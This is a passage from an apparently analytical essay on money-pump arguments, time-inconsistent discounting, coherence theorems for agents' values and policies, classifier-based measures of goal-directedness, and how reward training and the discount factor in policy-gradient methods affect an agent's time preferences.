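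A trader can exploit that motive as well. Suppose the sophisticated agent starts with the claim to 100 points on day 12, and only the trader could offer it 60 points for that claim on day 10. The agent knows it would accept, but on day 0 it would rather keep the claim, since it values the 60 points at 5.45 and the 100 at 7.69. If the trader offers on day 0 to stay away in return for 1 point, the agent pays, because 6.69 is better than 5.45. Yet it could have kept the 100 points without paying by refusing both offers. This has the same structure as Gustafsson's pump against agents with foresight, in which the victim pays at the start to avoid its own later choices. The payment would achieve nothing if a rival trader could make the day-10 offer instead.

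The resolute agent gives up 1 point on day 0 to get the 100 points and refuses to exchange them on day 10. When it starts with the 100 points, it gives up nothing and again refuses to exchange them.

| Agent | Starts with 60 on day 10 | Starts with 100 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Ends with the 60, having paid 2 | Refuses to pay the trader to stay away, then takes the 60 |
| Sophisticated | Keeps the 60, pays nothing | Keeps the 100, having paid 1 |
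| Resolute | Ends with the 100, having paid 1 | Keeps the 100, pays nothing |

Resolve protects the agent in both cases, but on day 10 the agent turns down 59 points for a claim that it then values at only 33.3. Gustafsson assumes that this is irrational. Under his principle of decision-tree separability, the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach, so a plan made on day 0 has no bearing on what is rational on day 10. Someone who rejects the principle can answer that the resolute agent never pays for something it could have had for free. The dispute makes little difference to behaviour, because an agent that always keeps to its plans makes time-consistent choices. An observer who saw only those choices could not tell whether the agent was keeping to a plan or preferred to wait.

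### What competition does to the pump

Economists call money pumps Dutch books, and have used them to dismiss inconsistent time preferences. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, describes two forms of the argument. The first is that agents who can be pumped will go bankrupt, so they won't be important in the economy. The second is that few people make trades that impoverish them step by step, so few people can have preferences that would lead them to make such trades.

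Laibson tests the argument on a consumer who lives for three days and owns 3 units of consumption for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3. The consumer values c units on a day at ln c, so each extra unit adds less value than the one before. On any day, the consumer gives that day full weight and every later day a weight of one half. Under this quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the consumer weights days 2 and 3 equally on day 1, but on day 2 gives day 3 half the weight of day 2, a change that a naive consumer doesn't expect.

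A monopolist on day 1 offers to replace the consumer's stream (3, 2, 1) with about (2.91, 1.46, 1.46). The consumer likes the even balance between days 2 and 3 and finds the new stream exactly as good as the old one. On day 2 the consumer no longer likes the even balance and accepts 1.84 and 0.92 in place of 1.46 and 1.46. The final stream is (2.91, 1.84, 0.92), smaller than the original on every day, and the consumer has lost about a third of a unit out of six. Laibson shows that this is the only equilibrium when a different monopolist makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer each day.

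With competing traders, consumption on any day trades one for one with consumption on any other. The consumer trades (3, 2, 1) for (3, 1.5, 1.5) on day 1, then trades back to (3, 2, 1) on day 2 and has lost nothing.

Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove in *Safety in Markets* that when consumers trade over time in a competitive economy, no consumer in equilibrium takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. This holds for any preferences that are separable over time and any beliefs consumers have about their own future behaviour. Selden and Wei add that the proof requires consumers to know future prices, which must not change between periods.

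When prices are fixed, every trade exchanges claims of equal market value, so trading cannot reduce a consumer's wealth. A consumer who spends all of that wealth therefore cannot end up with less on every date than they started with.

Separability matters because without it a consumer may prefer to give up wealth. Selden and Wei report an example in which the period-1 self cares only about consumption in period 3, while the period-2 self maximizes ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, with α between 0 and 1. Suppose α is one half, all prices are 1, and the consumer has consumed nothing in period 1. With 0.8 units of wealth left, the period-2 self will spend 0.6 and leave 0.2 for period 3. With only 0.5 units, it will leave all 0.5. A sophisticated consumer, who foresees this, is better off by period-1 standards losing 0.3 units, and so ends up in a Dutch book.

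Laibson and Yariv note in their abstract that a monopolist could exploit the consumers whom competition protects. Trading costs also weaken the protection. If each trade in Laibson's competitive example carried a small fee, the naive consumer would pay it twice to return to (3, 2, 1), while a sophisticated consumer would see no point in the first trade. Similarly, an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson's *Safety in Markets* (2004), finds that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only for agents who mispredict their own behaviour.

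Even without fees, a market that rules out money pumps can leave an inconsistent consumer worse off. In Laibson's example, a sophisticated consumer starts with the consumption stream (2.5, 2, 1.5) over three days. The consumer would like to keep it, but knows that on day 2 they will sell some of day 3's consumption. Their best response is to consume 3 units on day 1, and the final stream is (3, 2, 1). This is not a Dutch book, since consumption on day 1 rises by half a unit, but the consumer's preferences on each of the three days rank the original stream higher. A naive consumer ends up with the same result.

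These findings undercut both forms of the argument that Laibson describes. In a competitive market, inconsistent consumers need not go bankrupt, and an observer cannot infer from the absence of money pumps whether people's preferences are consistent. The observer may not be able to tell from their purchases either. Selden and Wei show that for logarithmic values like those in Laibson's example, a quasi-hyperbolic consumer buys the same things as someone with unchanging preferences. With Laibson's numbers, a consistent consumer who always weighted the three days at 1, 2/3 and 1/3 would also choose (3, 2, 1), although the monopolist can still pump the inconsistent consumer.

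### Contracts for customers who misjudge themselves

A firm that can write a contract with options has a more powerful tool than a trader making simple exchanges. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021), in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, work through a case with three periods, no interest and a customer whose total income is 1. The customer values consuming c units in a period at √c, gives every later period half the weight of the present one, and wrongly expects to be perfectly patient from period 2 onwards. The best fixed plan under the customer's present preferences is to consume 2/3 now and 1/6 in each later period.

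The firm offers 8/27 now, with a choice to make in period 2:

| Option in period 2 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 50/27 (about 1.85) |
| Alternative | 8/27 (about 0.30) | 7/81 (about 0.09) |

The baseline is so generous that the firm would make a heavy loss if the customer took it. The customer expects to take it, since a perfectly patient person would value it at 1.36 and the alternative at 0.84, and so expects the contract to be exactly as good as the best fixed plan. In period 2, however, the customer gives period 3 only half weight, values the baseline at 0.68 and the alternative at 0.69, and chooses the alternative. The firm pays out about 0.68 in total and keeps 0.32, nearly a third of the customer's income.

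This doesn't contradict Laibson and Yariv. The firm in the example profits because its rivals offer only fixed plans. When Gottlieb and Zhang then let firms compete with flexible contracts, profits fall to zero and customers get that money back. But the contracts still include a baseline that customers expect to choose and an alternative that they choose when the time comes, so customers still misjudge the plans they buy.

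The customer's loss shrinks towards zero as the contract gets longer. In each period the customer puts off the promised cut in consumption to the next one, so consumption is smooth until the last period, when the cut arrives. That one bad period matters less in a longer contract. Gottlieb and Zhang measure the loss by the customer's long-run preferences, which leave out the extra weight on the present, so a critic who used the present self's preferences would judge these contracts differently. Their result holds for general forms of present bias as well as the quasi-hyperbolic kind.

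Long contracts fail to protect present-biased customers in several realistic conditions. If customers can sign contracts with several firms at once, as they can with credit cards, no contract can hold them to a plan, and the loss persists however long the contract is. The loss also persists if firms don't know how strong a customer's present bias is, or if the contract concerns effort, which the customer keeps postponing. When the firm has all the bargaining power, a long contract wastes nothing overall, but the customer ends up worse off than with no contract, and the firm earns more than it would from a consistent customer.

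### When the risk is unknown

Some agents that discount hyperbolically cannot be pumped in this way, because their discounting comes from uncertainty about the risk that a promised reward will disappear before it arrives. Suppose this happens at a constant hazard rate λ. The chance that the reward survives to time t is then e^(−λt), so an agent that knows λ and has no other reason to discount will discount exponentially.

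Now let the agent be unsure of λ, with beliefs that follow an exponential distribution with mean k. That distribution has density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), so low hazards are the most likely and high ones are possible. The chance of survival is the average of e^(−λt) over these beliefs:

∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

This is the hyperbolic curve. Peter Sozou explained hyperbolic discounting this way in 1998. Fedus and colleagues built the same calculation into their agent as an average over discount factors, with λ written as −k ln γ.

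With k = 1, the agent values the two claims on day 0 just as the pumped agent did, and gives up 1 point to exchange 60 on day 10 for 100 on day 12. By day 10, the rewards' survival is evidence that the hazard is low, because a high hazard would probably have made them disappear. The agent's updated beliefs about the hazard again follow an exponential distribution, with a mean of k/(1 + 10k), which is 1/11. The chance that the later reward survives another two days is now 1/(1 + 2/11), or about 0.85. The agent values it at 84.6 points, so it keeps to its plan and refuses to exchange it for 60.

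Such an agent can still look inconsistent. On day 0, it chooses 60 points immediately over 100 in two days because it thinks the 100 have only a one-in-three chance of arriving. On day 10, it would make the same choice if the rewards came from a new source whose reliability it had not yet observed. An experimenter who assumed that the old and new sources were equally risky would mistake the agent's response to evidence for a broken plan.

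This defence holds only if the agent learns from how long the rewards have survived. The original pump still works on an agent that goes back to k = 1 for rewards it has watched survive for ten days, whatever explanation it gives for its discount curve.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The agents discussed so far could always rank the two claims, but an agent may have no preference between 60 points on day 10 and 100 on day 12 without being indifferent. Gustafsson calls this a preferential gap. Unlike indifference, a gap can persist after a small change in either option, so the agent might still prefer neither if the 60 fell to 59. Such an agent might choose the 100 on one date and the 60 on another without reversing any preference.

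Preference gaps violate completeness, which matters to the case for coherence because Gustafsson's argument for transitivity uses it. A complete agent needs a way to compare any two options, but it doesn't need a stored preference for every pair. Gustafsson compares such an agent to a calculator, which can add any two numbers without storing all the sums.

The simplest pump against gaps takes two steps. An agent with 60 points on day 10 may exchange them for 100 on day 12, since it doesn't prefer the 60. It may then exchange the 100 for 59 points on day 10, since it doesn't prefer the 100 either, which leaves it a point worse off than when it started. But its preferences don't require either exchange, so it might stop after the first, and the trader would only have swapped one claim for the other.

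Gustafsson argues that the agent has nonetheless done something irrational, and that the mistake must be in the first exchange. By the second exchange the 60 points were already out of reach, so he thinks their loss should not affect that choice. He concludes that an agent shouldn't give up an option when its later choices might leave it with a worse version of that option and cannot leave it with anything it prefers. An agent that follows this rule avoids the two-step pump.

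He then builds a pump that forces the careful agent to pay. Suppose the agent starts with the 60 points and has gaps between 58, 59 or 60 points on day 10 and 99 or 100 points on day 12. The trader makes up to four offers, and accepting one ends the dealing:

1. Pay 1 point and keep the rest, leaving 59 on day 10.
2. Pay 2 points and keep the rest, leaving 58 on day 10.
3. Take 100 points on day 12.
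4. Take 99 points on day 12.

If the agent refuses all four offers, it keeps its 60 points. It might accept or refuse the last offer, because it has no preference between 99 later and 60 sooner. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks ending with 99 instead of 100 and cannot lead to anything it prefers to the 100, so it would accept. That makes offer 2 a choice between 58 sooner and 100 later, and again it might choose either. Refusing offer 1 risks ending with 58 instead of 59 and cannot lead to anything it prefers to 59. The careful agent therefore accepts offer 1 and ends with one point fewer than it started with.

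Critics of coherence arguments in AI safety reply that no theorem shows that agents with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Other Dutch book results constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Only the money-pump arguments connect incomplete preferences to exploitation, and they depend on assumptions about how an agent with such preferences will choose.

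The critics propose a different rule, under which an agent never takes an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up 60 points for the 100 would therefore refuse to exchange the 100 for 59. The rule also prevents the four-offer pump. After refusing the 100 at offer 3, the agent will not take 99 at offer 4, and after refusing 59 at offer 1, it will not take 58 at offer 2. Refusing offer 1 can now lead only to 60 sooner or 100 later. The agent prefers the 60 to the 59 and doesn't prefer the 59 to the 100, so it has no reason to accept the 59. Sami Petersen has proposed a choice rule for incomplete preferences that avoids the pump in a similar way.

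The rule against choosing an option worse than one already turned down never makes the agent act against a preference, if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose the agent preferred B to C, but the rule forced it to take C because it had turned down some A that it preferred to B. By transitivity, it would also prefer A to C. An agent with foresight would not have given up A when both remaining options were worse.

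Gustafsson objects that the rule violates decision-tree separability. When the agent is choosing between 100 points later and 59 sooner, the 60 points are no longer available, and he sees no reason why they should still affect the choice. He responds similarly to the defence that the agent is certain it will break ties in favour of the 100. That certainty justifies the first exchange only if breaking the tie the other way would be irrational, and under separability it would not be.

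His reply bears on whether agents ought to have complete preferences, and someone who accepts separability has good reason to accept his conclusion. It is much weaker as a prediction of what preferences agents will have. An agent that remembers which options it has refused can avoid exploitation even if philosophers reject its reasons, so the threat of exploitation alone doesn't show that a capable agent will complete its preferences.

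With this protection, the agent must include a record of refused options in its state to satisfy memorylessness. The protection also depends on the agent's foresight. If an unexpected offer leaves it with two options that are both worse than something it refused, the rule permits neither. Within a single series of offers, each refusal rules out some later choices, so the agent's behaviour becomes harder to distinguish from that of an agent with a complete ranking. An experimenter looking for gaps in the agent's ranking would need to vary both the options it had already refused and the rewards on offer.

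## Coherence conditions on value functions and policies

In April 2024 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a test of coherence that, unlike a money pump, doesn't depend on a trader making the right offers. It checks for contradictions among an agent's valuations, or among its actions in different states. According to Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), his condition for policies is that some value function fits the policy and satisfies the Bellman equation with no immediate rewards.

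### Checking values without knowing the goal

Suppose an agent cares only about the state it is in when an episode ends. It earns nothing along the way and loses nothing by waiting. An earlier state is then worth as much as the best final state the agent can reach from it, and one can work this out a step at a time:

V(s, t) = the highest V(s′, t + 1) among the states s′ that the agent can reach next.

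In Wentworth's example game, a player has ten turns to change a number between 0 and 99 and is scored only on the final number. From 23, the permitted operations lead to 23, 25, 22 or 70. The value of holding 23 on turn 5 must therefore equal the highest value among those four numbers on turn 6. This is true whether the game rewards high numbers, low numbers or primes, because the goal fixes only the values on the last turn, and the rules determine how earlier values depend on later ones.

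The check is easy to follow in a smaller problem. A delivery robot leaves its garage, drives to one of three junctions, and parks for the night at one of three depots, and the value of its route depends only on the depot.

| Junction | Exits | Value if A, B, C are worth 10, 6, 2 | Value if A, B, C are worth 0, 5, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A or B | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | B or C | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | C or A | 10 | 9 |

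Suppose the robot has learned values of 10, 6 and 2 for the depots, and 10, 6 and 7 for the junctions. An inspector who doesn't know what the robot is for can still see that the 7 for junction 3 is a mistake, because the robot can get from there to depot A, which it values at 10, in one move. Wentworth thinks learning will often leave errors like this. For example, a person who keeps hearing that spreading some message is important may come to value spreading it whether or not that serves anything else they want.

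Many agents have no table of values to inspect, but the same condition applies to their policies. The question is then whether any value function that satisfies the equation would lead to the agent's actions. Here are two policies for the robot:

| Robot | At junction 1 (A or B) | At junction 2 (B or C) | At junction 3 (C or A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | A | B | A |
| Circular | A | B | C |

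Any values that rank A above B and B above C fit the consistent robot's choices at the junctions. Under these values, it must drive from the garage to junction 1 or 3, because going to junction 2 would leave it at depot B when it could have reached A. The circular robot's choices require A to be at least as good as B, B at least as good as C, and C at least as good as A, so all three must be equally good.

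If the depots are equally good, every policy is optimal, so the circular robot is trivially coherent. To rule this out, Wentworth suggests either requiring an agent to choose at random between options it values equally, which the circular robot does not do, or disregarding value functions that give everything the same value.

The cycle in the circular robot's preferences may never show in practice. If both robots always drive from the garage to junction 1, both park at depot A every night. A tester would have to place the circular robot at each of the three junctions to find the cycle.

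### Why immediate rewards remove the constraint

If the robot can earn rewards for individual moves, we can assign 1 point to each move in the circular robot's policy and 0 to every other move. The robot then earns the maximum at every step, so no other policy can do better from any state, whatever the discount factor. The same method makes any policy optimal in any environment. This is the simplest version of the argument that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Grace illustrates the argument with a creature that only twitches, which perfectly maximizes a utility function that ranks exactly those twitches above everything else.

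The construction still works if the robot also has a genuine goal. If the depots keep their values of 10, 6 and 2, the circular robot gives up 8 points by going to C at junction 3. A reward of 9 for that move makes it worth 11, more than the 10 for going to A. Junction 3 is now worth 11 and junction 1 only 10, so if the robot drives from the garage to junction 1, that move needs a reward too. A reward of 2 is enough, since it brings the total to 12. Working backwards, one can always find a reward big enough to outweigh whatever the policy gives up later.

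Immediate rewards can also make an inconsistent value table consistent. The robot's value of 7 for junction 3 is correct if driving through that junction gives a reward of −3. In general, any value function satisfies the Bellman equation if the immediate reward in each state equals that state's value minus the best value available next.

The condition therefore constrains only agents that are supposed to care only about distant outcomes. This limits its use for studying time preferences, because an agent that prefers sooner rewards cares about when they arrive. For example, an exponential agent with γ = 0.7 per day takes 60 points on day 10 over 100 on day 12, but takes 100 over 60 when both arrive on the same day. These choices look contradictory if only the final balances are compared, but the agent's time preferences are consistent.

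Failing the check also doesn't show that an agent is short-sighted. Someone may plan for years to get out of debt but refuse to lie, even if lying would be the quickest way to do it.

The check becomes effective again when an inspector knows the reward for every move and the discount factor, because the inspector can then use the full Bellman equation to find any value that doesn't satisfy it.

### The toy coherence theorem

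In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (August 2024), Wentworth and Lorell turned the condition on policies into a theorem. They assume that every action has a fixed result, that the agent always sees the complete state, and that only the final state has value. The agent's action may depend on both the state and the time. They prove that some policies are optimal only if all final states are equally good, and that these are exactly the policies whose choices contradict each other across all the final states.

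The proof starts with two states from which the agent could move to either A or B. Suppose the policy picks A from one and B from the other. If it is optimal, A must be at least as good as B and B at least as good as A, so they have the same value. If the policy leads from A to a final state X and from B to a final state Y, then X and Y must also have the same value. Another pair of opposite choices may link Y to Z, and a cycle like the circular robot's has the same effect. If such links connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only if they all have the same value. Otherwise, the final states form separate linked groups. The policy's other choices rank some groups above others without any cycles, so one can number the groups in an order that respects these choices and use the numbers as values.

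Wentworth and Lorell give the example of an agent that could move to any state at any time but always stays where it is. Staying could be optimal in every state only if all states were equally good. This agent fails the condition completely, but no trader can exploit it, because it refuses every exchange. An agent with gaps in its preferences might behave the same way. Wentworth and Lorell think their theorem is stronger because it does not involve trades or adversaries, but this also means that failing their condition does not show that an agent can be exploited.

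They argue that the result extends to nearly optimal policies, because a contradiction between two options then limits how far apart their values can be. For example, if the circular robot always comes within 1 point of the best choice at each junction, no two depots can differ in value by more than 2 points. The proof can also easily include random outcomes. But it fails when the agent can't see the whole state, because the value of its position then also depends on what it knows.

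### Objections to the theorem

A commenter on the post pointed out that the theorem doesn't constrain an agent that always starts in the same state if no two paths ever meet. Only one path then leads to each final state, so whatever the agent does is the best way to get where it ends up. Wentworth and Lorell agreed, but stressed that the theorem assumes the agent observes the entire state. Paths might never meet at the level of microscopic physics, but no real agent can observe the world in that detail. The commenter also doubted that the exception matters much in practice, since there are usually several ways to reach the same measurable result. For example, someone who cared only about the contents of a historical record in 2050 could do as they liked for 25 years and then alter the record.

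A related objection is that the state may include a memory of the agent's route. For example, the front and side doors of a building might both lead to prize rooms A and B. If only the room matters, an agent that goes to A from the front door and to B from the side door contradicts itself. But if the state includes the route, reaching room A by the front door and reaching it by the side door are different outcomes. An agent that gets 3 extra points for walking straight ahead could then have good reason to make both choices. The reply accepted that histories of this kind prevent paths from merging. Wentworth and Lorell also allow some rewards along the way, provided that there are long stretches without any, because the theorem restricts what an optimal agent can do during those stretches.

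How much history the state includes therefore affects whether a tester finds an agent inconsistent. A tester who ignored the agent's memory of refused offers might wrongly call it inconsistent, while including its entire history would make inconsistency impossible to find. Gustafsson's limit on which differences in history count is one way to decide how much to include.

The most serious objection, from a commenter, is that the theorem assumes what coherence theorems are supposed to prove. Coherence theorems usually start from preferences and derive a utility function, whereas Wentworth and Lorell start with values for the final states. They reply that they are asking whether a system maximizes utility over things far away in space and time. Almost any system maximizes some utility function, they argue, but usually one that concerns only what is close to it. A system that carries out long-term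 plans must behave as if it were maximizing a utility function over distant things, and the theorem gives a way to tell whether it does. The commenter accepted this as the intended scope, but still saw a large gap between having some preferences about the distant future and ruthlessly maximizing something there.

That reply answers the charge of circularity but narrows what the theorem can support. The theorem tests whether an agent is working towards a final outcome, but gives no reason to expect training to produce such an agent. A later review of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* defends the weak assumption that an agent will try not to harm itself by its own standards, and adds that what counts as harm depends on the agent's goals and environment.

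A 2025 forum post, *What do people mean when they say that something will become more …*, also raises the problem of unrestricted utility functions. It suggests allowing only utility functions that an agent cannot maximize until it is very capable, and justifying this restriction by showing which kinds of agents are unstable or lose out to others. That justification would need evidence about training and competition.

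### Counting the goals that fit a policy

One can ask how many goals fit a policy, rather than whether any does. Xu and Rivera compare two ways of producing a policy. The first draws rewards at random and finds the best policy for them. The second picks an action at random for each state. A policy's score is its probability under the first method divided by its probability under the second.

The delivery robot has eight possible policies for its three junctions, so a random choice of exits produces each with probability 1/8. If the depots have random values, all six rankings of them are equally likely, and each leads to a different consistent policy. Each of the six consistent policies therefore has probability 1/6 and a score of 4/3, while the two circular policies score 0.

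But if the random rewards belong to the six final moves instead of the depots, each exit at a junction is equally likely to be the better one, independently of the other junctions, so every policy has probability 1/8 and a score of 1. The score can separate circular policies from consistent ones only when several choices depend on the same later rewards.

For the same reason, the score depends on the discount factor. If γ is 0 and each move has its own random reward, every action is equally likely to be the best, and all policies again score 1. Xu and Rivera give a looser argument that short-sighted policies should get low scores. A tester who calculates scores with γ = 0.9 therefore assumes something about how much the agent should care about the future. A low score could mean that the agent is incoherent or simply that it is impatient.

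Counting every policy soon becomes impractical, since ten states with four actions each allow more than a million. Xu and Rivera instead train a classifier on equal numbers of reward-based and random policies. If the classifier assigns probability p to a policy being reward-based, the policy's estimated score is p/(1 − p), which is 1 for p = 0.5 and 9 for p = 0.9.

The first experiment tested whether reward-based policies could be distinguished from random ones in 10,000 small environments, each with ten states, four actions, deterministic transitions and γ = 0.9. The agent could always stay in its current state. Random rewards were placed on a random number of transitions, and half of the environments were paired with an optimal policy and the rest with a random one. The most useful feature was how often a policy stayed in the same state, followed by how many states it could move to from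 those it visited, and then by how long it took to settle into a loop. Reward-based policies tended to stay in place less and to visit states that led to more other states. Combining the features improved accuracy by only about 1 to 4 percentage points, and a small neural network did not do significantly better than logistic regression. Neither method could distinguish policies based on rewards for a few transitions from those based on rewards for all of them.

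The findings also depended heavily on the environment. When Xu and Rivera made the outcomes of actions random, they drew 10,000 sets of rewards and found that the best policies were spread almost evenly over the possibilities. The most common policy appeared between one and three times, even when they concentrated the rewards on fewer moves. The pattern was similar but slightly weaker in environments with fixed outcomes but no special structure. In these environments, the best policy for some reward looks much like a random one, so we would learn little about an agent from a low score.

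### Where the classifiers failed

Xu and Rivera then used Taxi, a simple game with 500 states and six actions in which a taxi collects a passenger and drops them off. They trained 50 agents on rewards for about 1% of the states and 50 on rewards for all of them. Classifiers distinguished the two groups on test data. In a separate comparison with random policies, the classifiers rated agents trained on the game's normal rewards as strongly reward-based.

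Other tests suggested that the classifiers were probably measuring how often the taxi stayed still rather than coherence. When the researchers took trained agents and replaced about half of the actions that left the taxi where it was with actions that moved it, the ratings went up. When they changed 70 to 80 of each agent's actions so that it got stuck in loops and no longer satisfied Wentworth's condition, the ratings stayed about the same. The ratings also didn't change when they swapped north with south and east with west but left the agents staying put wherever they had before. Xu and Rivera call the Taxi tests inconclusive and count the failure on incoherent policies as evidence against the method.

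They also considered whether Wentworth's condition was the wrong standard. Every 400 games during training, they measured the difference between the value an agent had learned for each action and γ times the best value in the next state. With no immediate rewards, this gap should shrink towards zero, but on average it grew.

Taxi has immediate rewards, so the increase is not evidence that training made the agent less coherent. The reward is −1 for each ordinary move, −10 for an illegal pickup or drop-off attempt, and +20 for a successful delivery. The full Bellman equation implies that a perfectly trained agent should have gaps of 1, 10 and 20. An agent whose values all start at zero, as is common, has no gaps before training. Subtracting the known rewards would have made the test fair. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that their comparison was probably unfair and that ruling out immediate rewards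 is a very strong assumption.

They also trained copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, to predict solutions to mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token of a solution and others from only one or ten random tokens. A classifier applied to the models' internal activity put them in the right order, even on a different set of problems. But these models learned from example text, not from rewards, and the classifier detected how they had been trained, not whether their choices were coherent.

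*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes a related measure that responds more clearly to random behaviour. It tested policies in Cliffworld, a small grid with a goal region, where they took a random action between 10% and 90% of the time. As the random share rose, the score fell towards zero, whether the measure used the environment's actual reward or allowed any utility function over states. The score also depends on the task. The best policy scored lower for the actual reward when the goal region grew from one square to as many as four, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked more like it was pursuing those squares than the whole region.

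*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using representation theorems to define penalties for a language model's incoherent answers, which developers could add to its training objective. Researchers can easily generate many test problems and can often calculate the penalties efficiently. The first application is to probability judgments. The paper also warns that a model could satisfy every axiom of expected utility and still have terrible probabilities and goals. Coherence in a model trained this way would show that the penalties had worked, but not that capable agents become coherent without them.

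## What reward training does to an agent's time preferences

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not explicitly penalize incoherence. Some people still expect it to produce coherent agents, reasoning that incoherent choices lose reward and that training makes such choices rarer. Whether training makes an agent's time preferences coherent depends on what the reward measures, which choices come up in training, and how the algorithm uses its discount factor.

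### What training can correct

The hyperbolic agent pays 1 point on day 0 to exchange 60 points on day 10 for 100 on day 12, then pays another point on day 10 to reverse the exchange. If a designer includes both offers in every training episode and uses points as the reward, the agent finishes each episode with 58 points. It would have 60 if it refused both offers and 99 if it accepted only the first. Paying twice is worse than refusing both as long as rewards on every date have positive weight, so successful training will make paying twice less common.

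The agent can stop paying twice in two ways, and both are coherent. The best plan is to take the 100 points and keep them if γ = 1, or to keep the 60 if γ = 0.7 per day. Training removes the contradiction in both cases, but the designer's objective determines how patient the agent becomes.

Grace lists selection procedures aimed at success as one source of the force towards coherence. However, she develops the argument mainly for agents that reform themselves, and expects the other cases to be similar, though she has not thought them through. She guesses that reform usually leaves an agent close to where it started. For example, an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to acquire an unrelated goal.

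She also describes an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. This agent is coherent, so it has no reason of its own to change, but its owner may have a reason to change it. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together could have done better. Similarly, an agent that fixes its weights to calendar dates is time consistent, but a developer who weights the dates differently has a reason to retrain it.

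The reward may also depend on something other than what an observer uses to judge the agent. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training agents to refuse certain acts however much good they would do. Its training schemes are designed to reinforce these constraints, although one might expect training to remove them because the agents violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. One scheme punishes an agent for prescribing a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even when the drug works. In another, one module proposes actions and a second vetoes those that are too risky, so the first learns to stop proposing them.

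Under either scheme, the agent earns the most reward by obeying its constraint, even when doing so doesn't maximize expected value. Barrington concludes that coherence arguments assume that reward depends only on the value of outcomes. He reports no experiments with such agents, but the reasoning also applies to time preferences. Suppose human raters give high marks for far-sighted plans and also for quick results. An agent could earn full marks by planning on day 0 to wait for the 100 points and then taking the 60 on day 10. Its choices between points are time-inconsistent, but further training on those marks would strengthen both habits. DReST, a method for training agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, also works by changing what the agent is rewarded for.

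Training acts only on choices the agent makes during training. Suppose every episode begins on day 10 with a choice between 60 points immediately and 100 two days later, and the reward is the number of points. The agent will learn to wait, but it never practices choosing between the same rewards on day 0, or waiting twenty days instead of two. Its choices in those cases depend on how it generalizes, and a preference reversal there would not lower its training reward. Training also puts little pressure on choices that rarely come up. If the offers to exchange and exchange back appear in one episode out of 10,000, an agent that accepts both and loses the fees averages 0.0002 points less per episode than one that refuses both.

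A defender of the prediction can reply that a general-purpose agent faces so many kinds of choices that a single consistent rule is easier to learn than thousands of separate habits. This may be true, but it is a claim about how agents generalize, so it needs evidence from trained agents, which the representation theorems and money pumps do not provide.

### Where the discount factor enters an algorithm

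Some reinforcement learning algorithms learn a value for each action and pick the action with the highest value. They multiply the value of the next state by the discount factor γ, as in the Bellman equation, so discounting affects every decision. Policy-gradient methods, which developers use for most language models, adjust the probabilities of actions directly. They make an action more likely when it leads to a high return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it.

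If the goal is to maximize discounted reward from the start of the episode, the update for step t should also be multiplied by γ^t, because improvements at later steps count for less when judged from the start. Most implementations leave this factor out. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), gives the standard formula with γ inside the return but no γ^t outside it.

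A small example shows the error caused by omitting the factor γ^t from the update. At its first decision, a policy continues with probability p and otherwise ends the episode with nothing. If it continues, it earns 1 point at its second decision with probability q. The point comes one step after the start, so the objective is γpq. Its derivative is γq with respect to p and γp with respect to q. Without γ^t, the update still uses γq for p but uses p instead of γp for q.

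No objective changes at those rates. If one did, changing p and q and then returning them to their starting values would leave it where it began. Start with both at 0:

1. Raise p to 1. The objective does not change, because q is 0.
2. Raise q to 1. The objective rises by 1, because p is 1.
3. Lower p to 0. The objective falls by γ, because q is 1.
4. Lower q to 0. The objective does not change, because p is 0.

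The policy is back where it started, but the supposed objective has risen by 1 − γ, so it cannot be a function of the policy. Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved more generally that the update most policy gradient methods approximate is not the gradient of any function. They also gave an example in which following this update leads to the worst possible policy under both the discounted and undiscounted objectives.

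This cycle resembles the one in the professor's preferences over contracts, but it occurs in the learning rule, and the trained policy need not have it. In the example, once p and q are above 0, both the exact update and the usual one push them towards 1. When a policy can set its action in each state independently, the missing factor mostly affects how fast it learns each action. The factor matters more in a neural network, where the same parameters determine the actions in every state, so improving one choice can make another worse.

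Shared parameters also make it harder to define a discounted objective. Suppose a network can represent only two policies. The first has a value of 10 from state A and 2 from state B, while the second has a value of 4 from A and 7 from B. To choose between them, the designer has to decide how much each state counts. If every episode starts in the same state, the designer can compare the policies' values from that state. If the task never ends, a natural choice is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it.

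But under that weighting, γ has no effect on which policy comes out best. Let r̄ be a policy's average reward per step and V̄ its average discounted value across the states it visits. The value at each step is the expected reward plus γ times the value at the next step. In the long run, the average value is the same at this step and the next, so

V̄ = r̄ + γV̄, and therefore V̄ = r̄/(1 − γ).

The policy with the highest average reward ranks first whether γ is 0.5 or 0.99. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) used this result in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* to argue for average reward as the objective in tasks that never end. Their argument is another reason not to infer an agent's patience from its γ, because an algorithm may use γ throughout learning without producing a policy that maximizes discounted reward.

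### Language models and the value of γ

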